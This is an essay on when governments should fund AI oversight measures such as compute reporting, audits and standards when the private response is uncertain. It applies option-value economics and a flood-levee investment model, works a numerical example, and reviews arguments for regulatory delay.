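# When governments should invest in AI safety infrastructure if the private response is uncertain

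## The decision and the ideas needed to analyse it

AI safety infrastructure is the set of publicly funded or legally required means a government uses to observe and check AI development. Examples are compute reporting, a duty to tell the government about very large AI projects; audit access, the right to examine a developer's models and records; and technical standards for testing, securing and documenting AI systems. A government can build any of these now, build a small part and decide about the rest later, or wait. It has to choose before it knows how private actors will react. These are the companies that train AI models, their investors, and the firms that evaluate models for a fee. Their reaction can defeat the purpose of the infrastructure; for example, if a reporting duty drives the largest projects abroad, the government may know less than it did before.

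The case for public involvement rests on treating AI safety as a public good, meaning something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its own precautions while the benefits spread far beyond it. Each company and each country can also hope to rely on the precautions of others. This is a reason to expect that some public measure will be worth its cost, but it does not determine when a government should pay for one.

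### What each measure involves

Compute means processing power. Under compute reporting, a company tells a public office when it carries out a training run above a set size or assembles a large cluster of specialised chips, or it reports what its tests of a model found. A training run is the period, often weeks or months, in which a model learns from data. The company pays for the filing, and its engineers and lawyers do most of the work because they hold the figures. Taxpayers pay for the public office, which receives the filings, compares them and keeps them secure. If the government later drops the duty, it can move the analysts and their computers to other work, but it cannot recover the months that officials spent drafting the rule or that companies spent building reporting systems. Nor can a company take back a trade secret that has leaked from the office's files.

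Audit access reaches further into the company. An auditor, who may work for a government institute or an independent firm, sets tasks for a model, reads test records and incident logs, interviews staff, and checks whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims. A deep audit may also require the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The auditor supplies the tests, and the developer has to provide secure access and engineers who can explain the findings. The government can pay for the audit, which keeps the auditor independent of the developer, or the developer can pay, which saves public money but gives the auditor a reason to please a client. Skilled people are the main asset, so a government that recruits and trains them and then closes the programme loses much of what it spent, since they will take their skills to other employers.

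Standards specify in writing how to test a model for a dangerous ability, how to guard its weights, and what to record about its training. Committees of engineers from companies, universities and public agencies draft them. Companies contribute staff time, and governments pay for their own experts and for the research that a sound test requires. None of this spending can be recovered. A larger irrecoverable cost may come later, because once companies have designed their procedures around a standard and contracts and laws refer to it, even a poor standard is expensive to abandon.

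None of the three measures by itself forbids a developer to train or release a model. A cap on training runs or a licence requirement for releases would do so, and the useful work that companies gave up while it was in force would be a further loss that nobody recovers.

A government can also build each measure in stages, starting small and expanding only if what it learns justifies the expense. It might ask the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to fill in a form before it pays for a national database. It might send a small team to one company before it founds an audit institute. Every version has a lead time, the interval between the decision and the day the measure works, so delaying the decision delays the protection.

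### How private actors may respond

A public measure can increase or reduce the amount or speed of AI development. Filings and audits take up engineers' time, and a company may hold back a project whose details it does not want to disclose. But customers and investors may trust an inspected industry more and put more money into it. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety measures may themselves advance what AI systems can do. For instance, a careful test of where a model fails is useful to engineers who want to make the next one stronger.

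Public spending can also change how much safety work companies do. It crowds in private spending when it raises private spending for the same purpose, and crowds it out when it replaces it. A public test method could crowd in private testing by making it cheaper, while a public audit team could crowd it out if a company decides it needs fewer testers of its own. The free-riding that Blomquist and colleagues describe among companies could extend to the state, with developers relying on the government's precautions as well as their rivals'.

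Companies may also respond by relocating or by avoiding the requirements. A company may train its models in another country, split a project so that each part falls below the reporting threshold, or redesign its methods to reduce the reported number. Development continues, but the government sees less of it.

One measure can cause all of these at once. For example, a government might require companies to report training runs above a certain size. An investor may read this as a sign that the rules have settled, and finance a larger run. The same company's safety staff, who now have to send test results to an official, may get a bigger budget. A smaller rival may shrink a project near the threshold to stay below it. These responses can occur together because the requirement changes costs, available information and expectations about future rules, which affect separate decisions by different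 people. So a government could not tell from a rise in AI investment after a new rule whether safety work had risen or fallen, or how much activity had become hidden from it.

Private actors also have to decide when to invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investment is hard to reverse and easy to postpone, which makes it especially sensitive to risk. He stressed the importance of stable, credible policy for governments that want to encourage investment. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, applied this to pollution rules, reasoning that firms that see some chance of a repeal would probably delay part of their spending on cleaner equipment until they knew. By analogy, a developer that expects the next government to abolish audits has little reason to build a secure facility for auditors. Governments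 therefore create some of the uncertainty about the private response.

### Why a worthwhile project can still be premature

Suppose a family finds a long crack in the wall of its house. A builder offers to underpin the foundations by pouring new concrete beneath them, but the family can't recover the money if the work proves unnecessary. The family's best guess is that the house is sinking and the repair is worth its price. But clay soil shrinks in dry summers and swells in wet months, and a crack from that cause may close by spring. If the family waits, it can underpin the house if the crack has grown and keep its money if the crack has closed, a choice it loses by paying today.

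Option value is the gain from being able to choose in spring. Repairing the wall now has to be better than deciding later, not just better than never repairing it. So a positive expected net benefit is not enough to justify an irreversible commitment today.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea to environmental economics, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year under the name "irreversibility effect". Their standard case is a tract of wild land that a government may develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average, as cost-benefit studies commonly do, ignores the chance to learn something before the second decision and so understates the case for leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option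 value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a notional tax on the irreversible choice, just large enough that a decision-maker who ignores future information still chooses correctly. The prefix "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept of option value that depended on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average results.

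The same reasoning developed separately in the study of business investment. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Dixit and Pindyck, compares an opportunity to invest with a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the option of waiting until next year, when it will know more about prices. Losing that option is a cost of building now, which the usual comparison of expected returns with expenses leaves out. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the environmental and business formulations are formally equivalent.

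Fisher also made clear that the result depends heavily on learning. If the family with the cracked wall would learn nothing new by waiting until spring, they would face the same choice then, with a worse wall. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis therefore recognises quasi-option value only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information are all present.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to clear up confusion on this point, which they found in an article by the economist Myrick Freeman. In their setting, quasi-option value is never negative, but the net advantage of waiting can be, because delay forgoes what the project would have earned in the meantime. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule for when to stop waiting and invest,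 which is once the loss from delaying the project exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. For a government considering an audit institute, that loss includes the harm that an earlier institute might have prevented.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Like pouring the concrete, waiting may have effects the family can't reverse. If the house really is sinking, a winter's delay can tear the drains and twist the frame beyond repair.

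Environmental economists have worked on this double problem for decades. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power stations that have to install scrubbers to clean their exhaust gases. Their owners cannot get that money back, so a standard cost-benefit analysis, which ignores the option to wait, is biased towards early action. But some pollution stays in the air for generations and some ecosystems never recover, so early action also has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit". This biases the standard analysis towards delay.

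Which effect is larger depends on the case, as Pindyck showed in 2001 with invented figures. A clean-up policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so a standard analysis would favour adopting it at once. In ten years, society will learn whether each ton of the pollutant does half or one and a half times its current damage, with equal chances of each. On these figures, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays at half the original rate, acting now is better by $162 million. If the original decay rate holds but society can recover nine-tenths of the policy's cost by repealing it after ten years, acting now is better by $98 million. The uncertainty about damage per ton is the same in all three cases, which differ only in how easily the harm or the policy can be undone.

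In this model, more uncertainty strengthens the case for delay, even when the average damage stays the same. When the two possible outcomes are no damage and double the present damage, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. Pindyck explains that society would adopt the policy anyway if damage doubled, so the value of waiting comes from not having spent $2 billion if the damage disappears. In the 1998 paper, where the government may act at any date, annual damage has to reach $32 per ton before adoption is worthwhile, twice the level that would suffice without uncertainty.

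These results apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for the assumptions that matter most to the results. In Pindyck's framework, a short delay adds only that period's emissions to a stock that builds up slowly, whereas adopting the policy commits society to costs over the whole future. The framework also assumes that society survives to make the later decision. A sudden AI catastrophe would violate both assumptions, because it could happen during the delay and leave nothing for the later decision to prevent. The pollution model fits better if AI harms arrive gradually and governments can correct them.

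The policy side of the comparison is doubtful as well. Pindyck warned in 1998 that his assumption of wholly unrecoverable policy costs might be extreme. A reporting office that a legislature can close is surely easier to undo than a scrubber on a power station. Yet he also noted, in the 2001 paper, that new policies are politically hard to adopt and existing ones are hard to change. This difficulty does not appear in any budget. It can be a reason to wait, because a bad AI rule would be hard to remove, but also a reason to act early, because a government that waited may be unable to pass a good rule quickly.

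### What time reveals and what only action reveals

By waiting until spring, the family will learn whether the crack has closed, but it will learn what kind of ground lies under the foundations only if somebody digs a hole.

Economists call the first kind of discovery passive learning and the second active learning. Fisher and Hanemann called learning "independent" if the information arrives whether or not the irreversible project goes ahead, and "dependent" if it arrives only because of the project. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the rock holds oil in commercial quantities. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for at least some development rather than for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann thought these cases were less common than proponents of this argument supposed.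 For instance, biological research can usually resolve uncertainty about a forest's environmental value without felling the forest.

Several of the unknowns about AI look passive from a government's point of view. Officials can learn by waiting how capable the next generation of models is, what accidents happen, and how companies react to another country's law. Researchers can settle further questions, such as whether a proposed test gives consistent results, without any new duty on developers. But much of the private response to a government's own measures is active in the strict sense. Officials can observe whether a domestic reporting duty moves training abroad, or whether their auditors displace a company's own testers, only after introducing the duty or the auditors. The experience of other countries is a partial substitute, and a weaker one when the other country is a more or less attractive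 place to build AI than their own.

How much action a government needs depends on how much more it learns from a larger attempt. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on the relationship between size and information, and that a moderate first step may be best where a tiny one teaches too little. For AI measures, the answer probably differs by question. A trial with two willing companies could show how many hours a report takes to prepare and whether officials can understand it. It would show almost nothing about avoidance, because companies that volunteer are the least likely to avoid the rule, and a cheap voluntary scheme gives no company a reason to relocate.

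*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models when such trials are worthwhile for a firm that is considering AI and can deploy it fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot, which is better than waiting only if the skills the firm builds through it are expected to be worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, writes about companies that buy AI, not states that oversee it, but the condition carries over by analogy. A pilot audit is more likely to meet it if the team stays on to conduct the next audit than if it disbands after the report. The model also includes the share of later technical progress that an early system can absorb without new investment. The lower that share, the weaker the case for full deployment today. For a government, this share depends partly on how rules are drafted. An agency that can revise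 a reporting threshold by notice can easily keep up with the technology, while a threshold written into a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it.

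## How private investment responds to public protection: a model from flood defence

A levee attracts homes and businesses to the land behind it, so it ends up protecting more than it did when it was built. Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, modelled this feedback after Hurricane Katrina, when officials in New Orleans had to decide how strong to make the levees before they knew how many residents would return. A government planning AI safety infrastructure faces a similar problem, because its measures may change how much AI development there is to oversee. The paper does not cover AI, so its results apply only by analogy, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

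### Protection and investment reinforce each other

The model describes one place and one possible disaster. The private assets there, such as homes and factories, are worth K and survive with probability p. Otherwise the owners lose everything, so the expected loss is (1 − p)K. The government buys protection at a cost c(p), which rises ever faster as p approaches 1 because the last small risks are the hardest to remove. Kousky and colleagues assume that owners care only about average results, as they might if insurers covered their whole loss, and that the government weighs benefits against costs and ignores political pressure.

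Suppose at first that K never changes. The government should then choose the p that minimises the expected loss plus the cost of protection:

(1 − p)K + c(p)

The minimum lies where the marginal cost of protection, c′(p), equals K. With $1 billion at risk, one more percentage point of safety prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so the government should keep building until the next percentage point costs that much.

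In reality K changes, because investors choose it. Let f(K) be the profit they would earn on perfectly safe capital after paying for labour and the normal cost of capital. Each extra unit of capital adds less to this profit than the one before. Investors maximise f(K) − (1 − p)K by adding capital until f′(K) = 1 − p, where the last unit earns just enough to cover its own risk. For example, a firm that usually requires a 15 percent return would require 20 percent if it had a 5 percent chance of losing everything. Better protection lowers the return that investors require, so K rises with p.

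Actual levees have had this effect. The Monarch levee in Missouri was low in 1993, and a flood covered the Chesterfield Valley behind it. After engineers raised the levee to withstand a flood with a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year, investment in the valley rose sharply. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared house building in areas with and without new levees, and found that a levee increased the rate of building by more than 50 percent. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. Governments also respond to investors. Builders kept putting up houses on flood-prone land around Sacramento, and in 2005 California's members of Congress secured $39 million to improve the area's flood protection.

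These two responses produce the paper's central result. Write b(p) for the investors' expected profit at each level of protection, once they have adjusted their investment to it:

b(p) = f(K(p)) − (1 − p)K(p)

A small improvement in protection saves a small fraction of K, so the marginal benefit b′(p) equals K(p). The extra investment this attracts adds no further benefit at the margin, because investors have already invested up to the point where one more unit yields no additional profit. Since K grows with p, the marginal benefit does too, so the benefit function is convex and its curve gets steeper as p rises. Economists normally assume the opposite, that the first units of a good are worth the most.

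The paper illustrates this with the profit function f(K) = √K − K/10, under which investors place about 0.7 units of capital in the area when p is 0.5 and 6.25 units when p is 0.9. One more percentage point of safety is therefore worth nine times as much when p is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

### How a government can stop too early

Marginal cost also rises with protection, so the marginal benefit and marginal cost curves both slope upwards and may cross several times. Each crossing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that the government has no reason to change p given what investors have built, and investors have no reason to change K given the levee. A low levee can therefore persist because it attracts too little investment to justify a higher one, even when a high levee would attract enough investment to justify its height.

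Kousky and colleagues draw a case with three crossings. Solving their equations puts the crossings at survival probabilities of about 77, 89 and 98 percent. A government that improved protection step by step would stop at 77 percent, because the next step costs more than it gains. Further steps become worth their cost again between 89 and 98 percent. The gain over that range is about five times the loss between 77 and 89 percent, so the government would do best to accept the loss and continue to 98 percent. Investors would then have about eight times as much capital in the area as at 77 percent.

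Society can end up at the worse outcome even if nobody is foolish or selfish. A single planner who chose both p and K to maximise total surplus would also satisfy c′(p) = K and f′(K) = 1 − p. These conditions hold at every local optimum, including the poor ones, so the government has to compare whole outcomes instead of checking only whether a small change would raise the surplus. Kousky and colleagues prove only that the worse outcome is possible. They use invented curves and do not estimate whether any real floodplain has several equilibria.

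By analogy, a country might have few companies selling medical AI because no trusted body can check their products, and no such body because there are few companies to check. A small pilot could look like a failure even if a full audit institute would pay for itself, because the pilot would be too small to give hospitals confidence and attract companies. Before making an exception to the usual advice to start small, a government would need evidence that the lack of trusted checks is holding companies back, rather than a lack of customers or skilled staff.

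The same reasoning counts against fixed rules of thumb. American flood policy often uses the 100-year flood as a benchmark, regardless of what a levee protects or costs. Kousky and colleagues prefer the Dutch approach, which followed a cost-benefit analysis after the 1953 flood. The most densely populated and economically important parts of the Netherlands have protection against a 10,000-year storm, and rural areas against a 1,250-year storm. Like the 100-year rule, a single reporting threshold for all AI training runs ignores differences in what the models could damage and what the reports cost.

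More investment can also make protection more expensive. If builders fill in wetlands that used to absorb floodwater, everyone in the area needs a higher levee to be as safe as before. Kousky and colleagues therefore let the cost of protection depend on K as well as p, and examine what happens if the area suddenly becomes more productive and attracts more capital. Protection usually still rises, because there is more to protect. It falls only if the marginal cost of protection grows more than in proportion to the assets. They expect this to be rare, and most plausible with threats such as terrorism, where assets become an attractive target once they are large enough. In that case, a big enough jump in productivity could eliminate the high-protection equilibrium, and the area would drop abruptly to the low one. AI model weights may also be an exception, since thieves will work harder to steal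 a more valuable model. If the cost of guarding weights rises fast enough with their value, an AI boom could leave them less secure even while the government spends more on security.

### Uncertain investment and the option to build higher

Kousky and colleagues next suppose that the government does not know how productive the area will be, and so how much investors will build. If it can set the level of protection only once, it should choose the level at which the marginal cost of protection equals expected investment: c′(p) = E[K(p)]. The decision then depends heavily on a forecast of investment. *Permits to Elicit Information*, by Luttmer, Zeckhauser and Kousky, cites a levee project along Lake Pontchartrain, near New Orleans, for which existing buildings supplied only 21 percent of the benefits needed to justify the cost. The other 79 percent were to come from new development that the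 levees would make possible.

Investors who are asked about their plans lose nothing by exaggerating. Luttmer and colleagues propose a scheme that makes a wrong answer costly. Every investor needs one permit per unit of capital. A permit costs, say, $1 before the government decides on the levee and $2 afterwards, and investors get $1 back for each unit they build. An early permit therefore costs nothing overall if the investor uses it and $1 if not, while a late permit costs $1 after the refund. Investors do best to buy early permits to match their median forecast of what they will build, because at that point they are as likely to need another permit as not. The government can add up the permits and build accordingly. It can also avoid a poor equilibrium by selling separate permits for each possible levee height and fully refunding those for the heights it does not choose.

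Property owners who pay only a small share of a levee's cost gain from buying too many permits, because the government responds with a bigger levee. Luttmer and colleagues would correct for this by raising the early permit price relative to the later one. An AI version might require permits for planned computing power, but developers would probably have the opposite incentive. A developer that dislikes audits would gain from buying too few permits, so that the government builds a small audit office, and the correction would have to raise the later price instead. The incentive to mislead is strongest for the largest investors, and only a few companies train the most capable models. A developer could also avoid needing a permit by putting its computers in another country.

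A government can usually add protection later, but it may cost more. In the model, a unit of protective capital, such as a section of levee, costs 1 in the first period and z in the second, where z is at least 1. Raising an existing levee is expensive because it needs deeper foundations, more land and a second round of planners and construction crews. Kousky and colleagues leave out reductions in protection because removing part of a levee costs more than the rubble is worth. Between the two periods, the government learns how productive the area is, and it expands the levee if the marginal benefit exceeds z.

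If each extra unit of spending brings less benefit than the last, a government that can expand protection later should spend less at the start than one that can choose only once. Spending early gives up the chance to wait and spend only if needed. The higher z is, the less the option to expand is worth and the more the government should build at the start. Kousky and colleagues note that this agrees with Pindyck's work on emissions.

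Kousky and colleagues give a police force as an example of z close to 1, because hiring another officer next year costs no more than hiring one today. Some AI measures are similar, such as employing analysts in a reporting office, as long as the labour market does not tighten. Secure facilities for examining model weights may be more like levees and cost more to expand later, because a building designed for one small team may need new walls, cables and guards before it can hold five teams. If so, a government has more reason to start small with analysts than with buildings.

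The result changes if the marginal benefit of spending does not fall steadily. A low levee may protect fields but attract nobody, so extra spending soon brings little benefit. Past a certain height, the levee is good enough for shops and houses, and the marginal benefit rises as they arrive. At very high levels it falls again. In this case, the option to expand can *increase* the best initial spending. Suppose the government starts low and later finds that demand justifies a high levee. The first parts of the extension will cost more than they return, and only the later parts will make up for the loss. Building more at the start would leave fewer of these loss-making parts to buy later at the higher price z.

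The option to expand later can raise or lower initial spending, depending on how likely very strong demand is. If it is unlikely, an expansion will probably include some loss-making parts, and building more at the start can be worthwhile. If it is likely enough, even the first parts of an expansion will tend to pay for themselves, and the option lowers initial spending, as it usually does. The option can also change the better starting level from low to high, or from high to low. A government therefore should not decide to start small merely because it can expand later. It also needs to know whether a small measure works on its own or becomes useful only beyond a certain size.

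### What changes when outsiders bear the harm

In the levee model, investors bear their own losses or pay for them in advance through insurance premiums. Kousky and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite true even of floods. Governments tend to rescue flooded communities, and investors who expect a rescue build too much in dangerous places. With AI, much of the harm from a serious failure could fall on people who neither own the system nor use it. A developer that ignores this harm will invest more than is good for society, and a measure that makes AI development more attractive will increase this overinvestment.

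Suppose an AI disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost outsiders $100 million, so their expected loss is $10 million. A public measure cuts the chance to 8 percent, which lowers the expected loss to $8 million if the amount of AI development stays the same. If the measure attracts 10 percent more development and the harm grows in proportion, the expected loss is $8.8 million, and the new development has cancelled two-fifths of the gain. A 25 percent increase in development cancels the whole gain, and any larger increase leaves outsiders worse off than they were without the measure. Georgic and Klaiber raise the same possibility for levees, where new building may offset part of the reduction in flood risk.

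The levee model can be extended to include this effect. Let h be the harm to outsiders for each unit of capital lost, so that they expect to lose h(1 − p)K. The marginal benefit to society of better protection is then

(1 + h)K − h(1 − p)K′(p)

where K′(p) is the rate at which investment grows with protection. The term (1 + h)K is the loss that better protection prevents, for investors and outsiders together. The term after the minus sign is the harm that newly attracted investment brings to outsiders. Nothing like it appears in the original model, because investors there have already counted the whole cost of a disaster when deciding how much to build.

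The subtraction can be large. With the paper's profit function, the outsiders' expected loss triples as p rises from 0 to 0.9. It then begins to fall, but stays above its level with no protection until p exceeds 0.99. Investment under this function grows more than a hundredfold between no protection and complete safety, a response so strong that the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI. They do show that a measure can make each unit of development safer and still increase the total danger to other people. Society as a whole may still gain if the extra development is valuable enough, but the outsiders will not necessarily share in that gain.

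Real levees have harmed outsiders too, though mostly in a different way, by pushing water onto neighbouring land. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeat house sales to study levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. House values rose by 2.8 percent on average in the protected areas and fell by as much as 1.1 percent in nearby areas where flood risk increased. The levees brought total benefits of $862 million and moved $631 million of flood risk onto other people's property. About 30 percent of the projects harmed property in another county, and the local government that helped pay for the levee had little reason to consider those losses. No comparable estimate exists for AI, but the levee figures are a reason to look for harm outside the group that a measure is supposed to help.

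Protection can also replace frequent small losses with rare large ones. UC Davis reports that the Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because levee failures are catastrophic. The model cannot represent this because, in the model, every disaster destroys everything and protection changes only how often disasters happen. An AI measure could have the same fault if it prevented many small accidents but encouraged people to rely on systems that would do great harm when they failed.

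It also matters who profits from public protection. When Kousky and colleagues add land and wages to their model, landowners receive the whole benefit through higher land prices. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the earth scientist Nicholas Pinter criticised the levees around Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento, because property developers took the profits while residents and taxpayers took on the long-term risk. He thought levees were appropriate for protecting valuable districts that already exist, such as downtown Sacramento. If AI developers would gain the most from a public assurance scheme, we can expect them to lobby for it whether or not it makes other people safer.

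One response is to make developers bear more of the harm, for instance through liability or a charge on risky projects, though Kousky and colleagues warn that taxes on building in dangerous places may be politically infeasible. Another is to restrict the projects themselves. Kousky and colleagues count a government ban on draining swamps as a form of protection. Restrictions on floodplain building seem to have had some effect in the United States, where *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* credits legislation with reversing the faster development that used to follow levee construction.

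AI safety infrastructure also differs from a levee in that a report on a training run makes nobody safer until someone acts on it. Investors may feel reassured by the report even if nobody does. In Missouri, Wal-Mart's decision to open a store in the Chesterfield floodplain persuaded other businesses that the levee must be good enough, and one owner gave this as his entire reason for not worrying. AI investors could likewise take the existence of an audit office as a sign of safety. K would then rise while p stayed the same, and outsiders would face more danger than if the office had never opened.

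Audits and reports also take up a developer's time, whereas businesses behind a levee don't have to do anything. If that burden is greater than the reduction in the developer's own expected losses, investment will fall as protection rises. Protection and investment then no longer reinforce each other, and the model has at most one equilibrium. The argument for a large early measure to escape a poor equilibrium would no longer apply. Whether AI companies would invest more or less in response to protection is an empirical question. Kousky and colleagues chose cases in which private spending on protection is minimal and left it out of the model, so the model cannot show whether public audits would lead developers to do more or less safety work of their own.

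### A numerical example of building fully, in stages or later

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government can act on two dates. The value at stake is the expected loss from AI failures if the government does nothing. It is either 10 or 40, with equal chances, depending on how much development takes place, and all of the loss would come after the second date. A small measure costs 2 and saves 0.1 of the value at stake, while a full measure costs 6 and saves 0.3. A government that starts with the small measure can expand it to the full one later for 5. Choosing the full measure from the start would have cost only 4 more than the small one, so the relative price of expanding later, z, is 5/4, or 1.25.

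If the government builds the full measure at once, it spends 6 and saves 12 if the value is 40, but only 3 if it is 10. If it starts small, it expands only when the value turns out to be 40, because expanding costs 5 and saves a further 8 at that value, but only 2 at a value of 10. If it waits and learns the value for free before the second date, it builds the full measure when the value is 40 and nothing when it is 10.

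| Plan | Net gain if the value is 10 | Net gain if the value is 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full measure now | −3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Small measure now, expanded only at 40 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Wait, then build fully only at 40 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Waiting is the best plan on these assumptions. The government avoids wasting money when little is at stake and loses nothing by starting late. The full measure would pass a simple cost-benefit test because its expected gain is positive, but it ranks below all the other options.

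This ranking holds only if the uncertainty is large. If the value at stake were either 20 or 30, with the same average of 25, the full measure would still gain 1.5. Waiting would also gain 1.5, because the new information would no longer improve the decision. Staging would gain only 1.

With the original values restored, waiting gains less if a measure begun at the second date might come too late, either because recruiting auditors takes longer than expected or because a dangerous model appears sooner. If the chance of this is q, waiting gains 3(1 − q) on average. Staging still gains 2, provided that the government can expand an existing measure in time. Waiting is therefore worse than staging once q exceeds one third.

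Staging can be the best plan only if an expansion is less likely to come too late than a new measure. If both are equally likely to come too late, staging gains only 2 − 1.5q, and the best plan is to wait when q is below one half and to build fully at once when q is above it. A small audit team is therefore a good first stage only if it shortens the time needed to create a large one, for example because its members can train new recruits and already know how to get access to the companies.

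The early measures gain more if some harm could occur before the second date. If a further 5 were at stake before then, and the measures worked immediately, the full measure would save 1.5 of it and gain 3 in total, as much as waiting would gain if there were no risk of being late. The small measure would save only another 0.5.

The example so far assumes passive learning, in which the government finds out the value at stake whether or not it acts. But companies may reveal their response only after a measure exists, just as a firm in Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) discovers how much effort a job will take only by doing the work. In that case, a government that waits knows no more at the second date than at the start, and it has no later date at which to expand. Its best option is then to build the full measure without knowing the value at stake. This gains 1.5 on average,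 or less if the measure might come too late, while staging still gains 2.

But the small measure must be large enough to provoke the response the government wants to observe. If the government learns nothing from it, staging gains only 0.5 whether or not the government expands, and the full measure is better. Staging is better than building fully at once only if the small measure has more than a two-thirds chance of revealing the true value. A modest duty on every large developer is more likely to meet this condition than a voluntary trial.

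If expansion costs 6 instead of 5, staging gains 1.5, no more than building fully at the start. A government can keep the cost of expansion down by designing the small measure to be expandable, for instance by collecting reports in a format that a larger office could also use.

Finally, if the measures attract development whose harm to outsiders cancels a quarter of what the measures save, the full measure loses 0.375 on average. With this offset, if the government learns the value for free, staging gains 0.375 and waiting gains 1.5, so waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds three quarters. The offset would also make it more valuable to combine the measure with liability or a limit on risky projects, because a developer that must pay for harm to outsiders has less reason to expand in ways that cancel the public benefit.

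## The case for waiting

A government does best to wait if it will learn something useful for free and can still act in time afterwards. Several American policy analysts believe that AI regulation meets both conditions. Will Rinehart, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), has made their case in terms of option value. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses the pacing problem, the growing gap between fast technology and slow law. Rinehart thinks it is often better to wait and see where problems arise than to make the law catch up, which is what people who worry about the gap usually want. A government that writes new rules for every innovation, he argues, risks getting them wrong.

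Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance. In Dixit and Pindyck's work, a firm holds such an option until it builds its factory. Regulators hold one too, since they can use their authority now or keep it in reserve. Rinehart concludes that the total value of a new regulation includes its immediate net benefits and the value of preserving flexibility. But the value of flexibility should be subtracted, because a binding rule uses it up. The rule's immediate net benefits therefore have to exceed the value of the lost option. With this correction, the theory still supports his view that a regulator may do better to wait.

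Rinehart also admits that waiting keeps regulators flexible but leaves companies that use AI uncertain about the rules. He thinks this is why large technology firms often ask for federal legislation, since one clear rule costs them less than a string of state laws and lawsuits. But he argues that a badly designed law, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

### The law that already applies

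Waiting looks less risky if AI is already subject to law. In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Rinehart cites a case the Department of Justice won against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, a Federal Trade Commission settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an unfair algorithm, and an announcement by the Massachusetts attorney general that the state's existing powers extend to AI. Rinehart recommends that legislators fill gaps in such laws, focus on harms that have occurred, and avoid giving the work to new agencies.

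Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, make a similar case for the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Courts can apply the law of defamation or defective products to AI without a new statute, and a standard such as "reasonable care" adapts to new facts. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that legislators could not have predicted. The economist Tyler Cowen also points to informal oversight, writing in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) that the major AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress.

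Most of these laws apply after an identifiable person has suffered a loss. A court needs a plaintiff, and there is none when a company gets a dangerous result in an internal test. None of Rinehart's examples requires a developer to report a large training run or let an outsider examine a model. Existing law is therefore a reasonable substitute for new liability rules, but a poor substitute for ways to observe AI development.

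### Permissionless innovation

In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Adam Thierer of the institute, another free-market think tank, defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when innovators don't need approval in advance. The opposite is the precautionary principle, which requires them to ask first. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

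Thierer's argument is mainly a rule about the burden of proof. If waiting taught a government nothing, Rinehart's option to wait would be worthless, but Thierer could still say that the advocates of a restriction had failed to prove their case.

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, urged Congress to act promptly. He wanted a national framework that favours growth and keeps out European-style regulation, and he quoted a warning that paperwork favours companies with the resources to get through it. Such a framework would also be a commitment, and if it displaced state laws, states would lose the option to respond to what they learn.

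### How early rules fix the wrong variable

The main argument for delay is that new technology can make a safety law outdated when it is already hard to amend. Legislators can't measure danger directly, so they base rules on something companies can measure or identify, such as the cost of a training run or the type of machine. New technology then changes how that variable relates to the danger. By that time, companies have designed their procedures around the rule, and compliance workers have an interest in keeping it. Dickinson and Frazier call such laws "sticky statutes".

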